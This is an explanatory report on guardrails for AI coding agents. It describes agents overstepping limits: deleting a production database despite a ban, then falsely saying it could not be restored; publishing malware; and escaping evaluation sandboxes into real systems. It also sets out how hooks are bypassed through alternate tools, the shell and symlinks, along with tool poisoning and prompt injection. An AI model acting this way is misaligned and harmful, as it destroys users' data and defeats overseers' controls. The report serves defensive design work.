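In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Although he had told the agent to make no changes, it deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. No attacker was involved. Lemkin's ban on changes existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and the agent had direct access to live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, and that it was working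 on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

The same month, an attacker inserted a malicious prompt into Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant for VS Code, and Amazon shipped it to users in an official release. The prompt contained instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon's security bulletin AWS-2025-015, the attacker had used a repository token with excessive permissions, and a syntax error in the malicious code kept it from running. Amazon revoked the token and released a clean version. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the change, and a careful review of the release might have caught it.

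### Incidents in 2026

Trent describes an intrusion at a software company, which the security firm Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker hijacked an active session with a coding assistant, which then recommended a malicious package. Once installed, the package stole access tokens, repository secrets and source code. The attacker then used a worm that spread through about 100 internal repositories and infected one of the company's own published packages. Judging by this account, nothing checked the recommended package independently, and the stolen tokens gave access to far more than one project.

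In another 2026 case, a worm infected more than 400 packages in npm, the public library of JavaScript packages, and stole cloud keys and deployment secrets, according to a Unit 42 report cited by Heaton. The worm also planted hooks that ran it again whenever a developer opened a project or started a session with a coding agent. Trent notes that removing an infected package may not remove these hooks, because they are stored in settings files elsewhere. The missing control was a check on changes to those files.

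Two incidents that companies disclosed in July 2026 involved no outside attacker. In one, the isolation around a cybersecurity evaluation at Anthropic failed, and Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing code that stole credentials. According to Trent, the package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and the credentials stolen from it gave access to further systems. The model had noted in its reasoning that publishing real malware would be wrong, but it continued because it believed it was still in a simulation. A working network block would have stopped the package regardless of whether the model knew it was outside a simulation.

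OpenAI disclosed that its own models had left an evaluation sandbox and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples* (Karliner, 2026) presents this as an eighth example of the pattern Pillar had described the day before. The comparison is a little loose, since Pillar's cases involve a developer's computer and mostly require a malicious instruction from outside. In OpenAI's case, the sandbox failed to contain models that nobody outside the company was trying to steer.

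Preventing the losses at Replit, Anthropic and Hugging Face required limits that hold when the agent itself makes a bad decision. Defences against prompt injection would not have prevented them, because nobody had injected anything. In the Amazon Q and Mandiant cases, the channels through which people and agents receive software also needed protection.

### An edit tool and the routes around it

A structured edit tool lets the harness check a file's path before anything changes, but the check protects the file only if every way of changing the file goes through it.

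In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (2026), Markus Eisele describes how easily a check attached to a single tool can fail. He wanted an agent to change some Java code and its tests without touching the application's configuration, so he wrote a hook to reject edits outside two folders and attached it to the tool for writing files. The agent made the right changes and the tests passed, but he saw from the trace that it had used a different tool, one that applies patches, so the hook had never run.

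The check's failure did no harm because the agent had edited only the files Eisele wanted changed. The result would have looked the same had the check worked, so only the trace revealed the failure. Eisele then extended the hook to all four of the agent's editing tools, but he acknowledges that shell commands could still change the protected file.

He also found that checking the text of a path wasn't enough. A link in an allowed folder can point to a protected file somewhere else, so his hook had to work out where each path led before it made a decision. A schema can't describe where a path leads, because the file system determines that.

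A developer can close the remaining gap by removing the shell or by having the operating system enforce the same limits on it. The experiments on office work suggested that removing the shell can make an agent much less capable, so the sandbox remains the main protection for most coding agents. Typed edit tools are still useful alongside it, partly because they produce a clearer trace.

### Schemas that are wrong, out of date or malicious

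A check on a tool call also depends on an accurate description of the call. According to the documentation for Eisele's agent, a hook would find the tool's arguments in a field called "input". His hook couldn't find that field, so it blocked an edit it should have allowed. He changed the hook to accept any of three field names.

His hook at least failed safely, because it rejected calls it couldn't read. If it had let such calls through, it would have enforced nothing, and he would have seen no error message.

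A schema can also become outdated when a tool's developer changes the tool after review, whether innocently or on purpose. The risk is greater than with ordinary documentation because the model acts on the tool's description. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious tool description can work as a prompt injection, an attack it named tool poisoning. It also warned that a tool's provider could change the description after the user had approved it, and recommended that clients store a fingerprint of the approved description and check the current description against it before each use.

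This is the check that was missing in Plugin4Shell, applied to descriptions instead of code. A matching fingerprint shows that the description is the one somebody approved, but not that it is truthful or that the tool's code matches it.

Even obtaining a schema can create a risk, because some editors download schemas automatically from addresses in project files. AlgeriaTech's *A New Class of Developer Tool Exploitation* reports that RoguePilot, an attack on GitHub Copilot, used this feature to steal secrets. The fix changed the download behaviour and addressed two other weaknesses, but left the model as susceptible to injected instructions as before.

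Reviewing every schema by hand is impractical. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools take actions instead of only reading data. The paper also cites work showing that the protocol's servers often run with broad access to their host computers, so an inaccurate schema may describe a tool with far more power than its task requires.

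### Whose authority a call uses

In several of these cases, the agent had valid credentials and used a tool it was allowed to use. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorisation, and distinguish it sharply from authentication. Authentication, such as checking that a token is valid, establishes only which agent is making a request. Authorisation decides whether that agent may perform a particular action for a particular person and task.

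They arrange everyone involved in a call in five layers:

| Layer | Who or what it is | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human user | Delegates a task, and is the source of legitimate authority |
| 1 | The operator | Sets policies, chooses tools and supplies credentials |
| 2 | The main agent | Plans the task and selects tools |
| 3 | Sub-agents | Carry out parts of the plan |
| 4 | Tools | Perform the action, and may return untrusted text |

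As authority passes down these layers, it should only shrink. A sub-agent that summarises a bug report, for example, does not need the user's right to publish a release. In security, a confused deputy is an intermediary that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. GitHub's agent workflow in the GitLost report is a clear example, because it used its access to private repositories for an outsider who had none.

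Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation as well as a weakness of the model. The agent acts on text from layer 4 as if it had the authority of layer 0. To detect this, the software has to track who delegated authority to whom and where the information behind the call came from. In the Copilot CLI case, the agent was running with its user's permissions, so the delegation was in order. Only the origin of the instruction, an unfamiliar web page, showed that something was wrong.

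They therefore want software to decide whether to authorise each call when it is made, instead of granting an agent broad access at the start of a session. The decision should depend on the chain of delegation, the operation, its target and arguments, the scope of the task, the current session, and the evidence of where the data came from. Much of this overlaps with the twelve fields that Kekatos and colleagues want in every trace. A harness that recorded those fields could use them to authorise calls and to audit the calls later.

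Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying principles are not new, and the architecture they derive from them is a proposal. They say existing systems mainly lack enforcement while the agent is running and limits on the combined effect of many permitted calls. One such limit is the cap on total withdrawals that MonPoly checks, but coding agents need limits that are harder to state. Reading a secrets file and contacting an outside server may each be part of the task, but contacting the server after reading the file may leak the secrets.

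They also want a person to be able to see what an agent did with delegated authority, intervene while it is working and contest the result afterwards. They found few documented deployments that could reliably trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within the authority that person had delegated and allow a challenge later.

### Sandboxes and protected files

Researchers and vendors largely agree on which controls a coding agent needs, but have published little about how much harm each prevents. For example, Anthropic's figure for its sandbox measures how often the agent interrupts its user, not how many attacks or accidents the sandbox stops.

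Cohen and colleagues recommend that a sandbox forbid everything by default and allow only what the agent needs. The Antigravity profile allowed everything by default and blocked specific operations, so its designers had to anticipate every dangerous feature of the operating system. They also recommend restricting access to background services such as Docker, which runs programs in containers and can have broad control over the computer. Where possible, helper programs that run files from the project should be under the same limits as the agent.

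That last recommendation addresses the weakness behind most of their findings. If the editor's Python extension runs inside the same sandbox as the agent, running a file the agent has tampered with gives the agent no extra access. But some helpers may need access that the agent should not have.

Protecting particular files is easier but less complete. A harness can require approval before the agent creates or changes editor tasks, hooks, Git configuration or its own settings. This would have prevented the self-approval in CVE-2025-53773. But one of the Cursor findings was a way around such a rule, which protected Git's data only under its usual name even though Git also accepts other names.

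Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest recording whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file. A policy could then restrict every program that runs agent-written files, whatever the files are called. Pillar's own product works in a similar way. Costa and colleagues and Louck similarly label arguments and memories, and labelling files presumably has the same weakness if a file loses its label when another program copies it.

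GitHub gives Copilot CLI separate permissions for tools, file paths and web addresses, which lets a developer allow edits in one folder without allowing network access. A single option removes all three limits. A developer who runs the program from a script must let all tools run without confirmation but can still restrict which tools the model has. Automated runs depend more on the sandbox and on credentials with limited access, since nobody is there to refuse a call.

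### Credentials, branches and review

Narrow credentials limit the damage when other controls fail. Heaton advises developers to keep production secrets off their machines and to give an agent its own identity, with access only to the repository and environment it needs. His example is Codex Cloud, which runs on OpenAI's servers and can join a company's private network through the networking service Tailscale. Tailscale warned that Codex could reach almost everything on that network by default, and recommended giving it a separate identity with its own rules.

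This control doesn't depend on the model's judgement or on any understanding of the task. It would have limited the damage in the Mandiant case and kept Replit's agent away from live data. It mostly adds administrative work, since somebody has to create the accounts and decide what each one may access.

Branch protection is a repository setting that prevents direct changes to important branches. Teams usually combine it with a rule that a person must review each change before it joins the main branch. The repository's server enforces both rules, so an agent without administrator rights can't disable them by editing files on a developer's machine. Branch protection can also prevent an agent from rewriting the history of the main branch.

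Review can fail because a single changed line in a dependency list or settings file is easy to miss. Heaton and Miner both advise reviewing agent settings and editor tasks as carefully as code.

Review before merging can also come too late, because workflows may run on a branch that nobody has reviewed. *Copilot or Coconspirator* (2026) explains that on GitHub, workflows on a project's own feature branches can access the project's secrets. Copilot can write such workflows, so GitHub began requiring approval for every workflow run that Copilot triggered. Because the requirement depended on who triggered the run rather than who wrote the workflow, it did not stop other people from triggering a workflow that Copilot had written.
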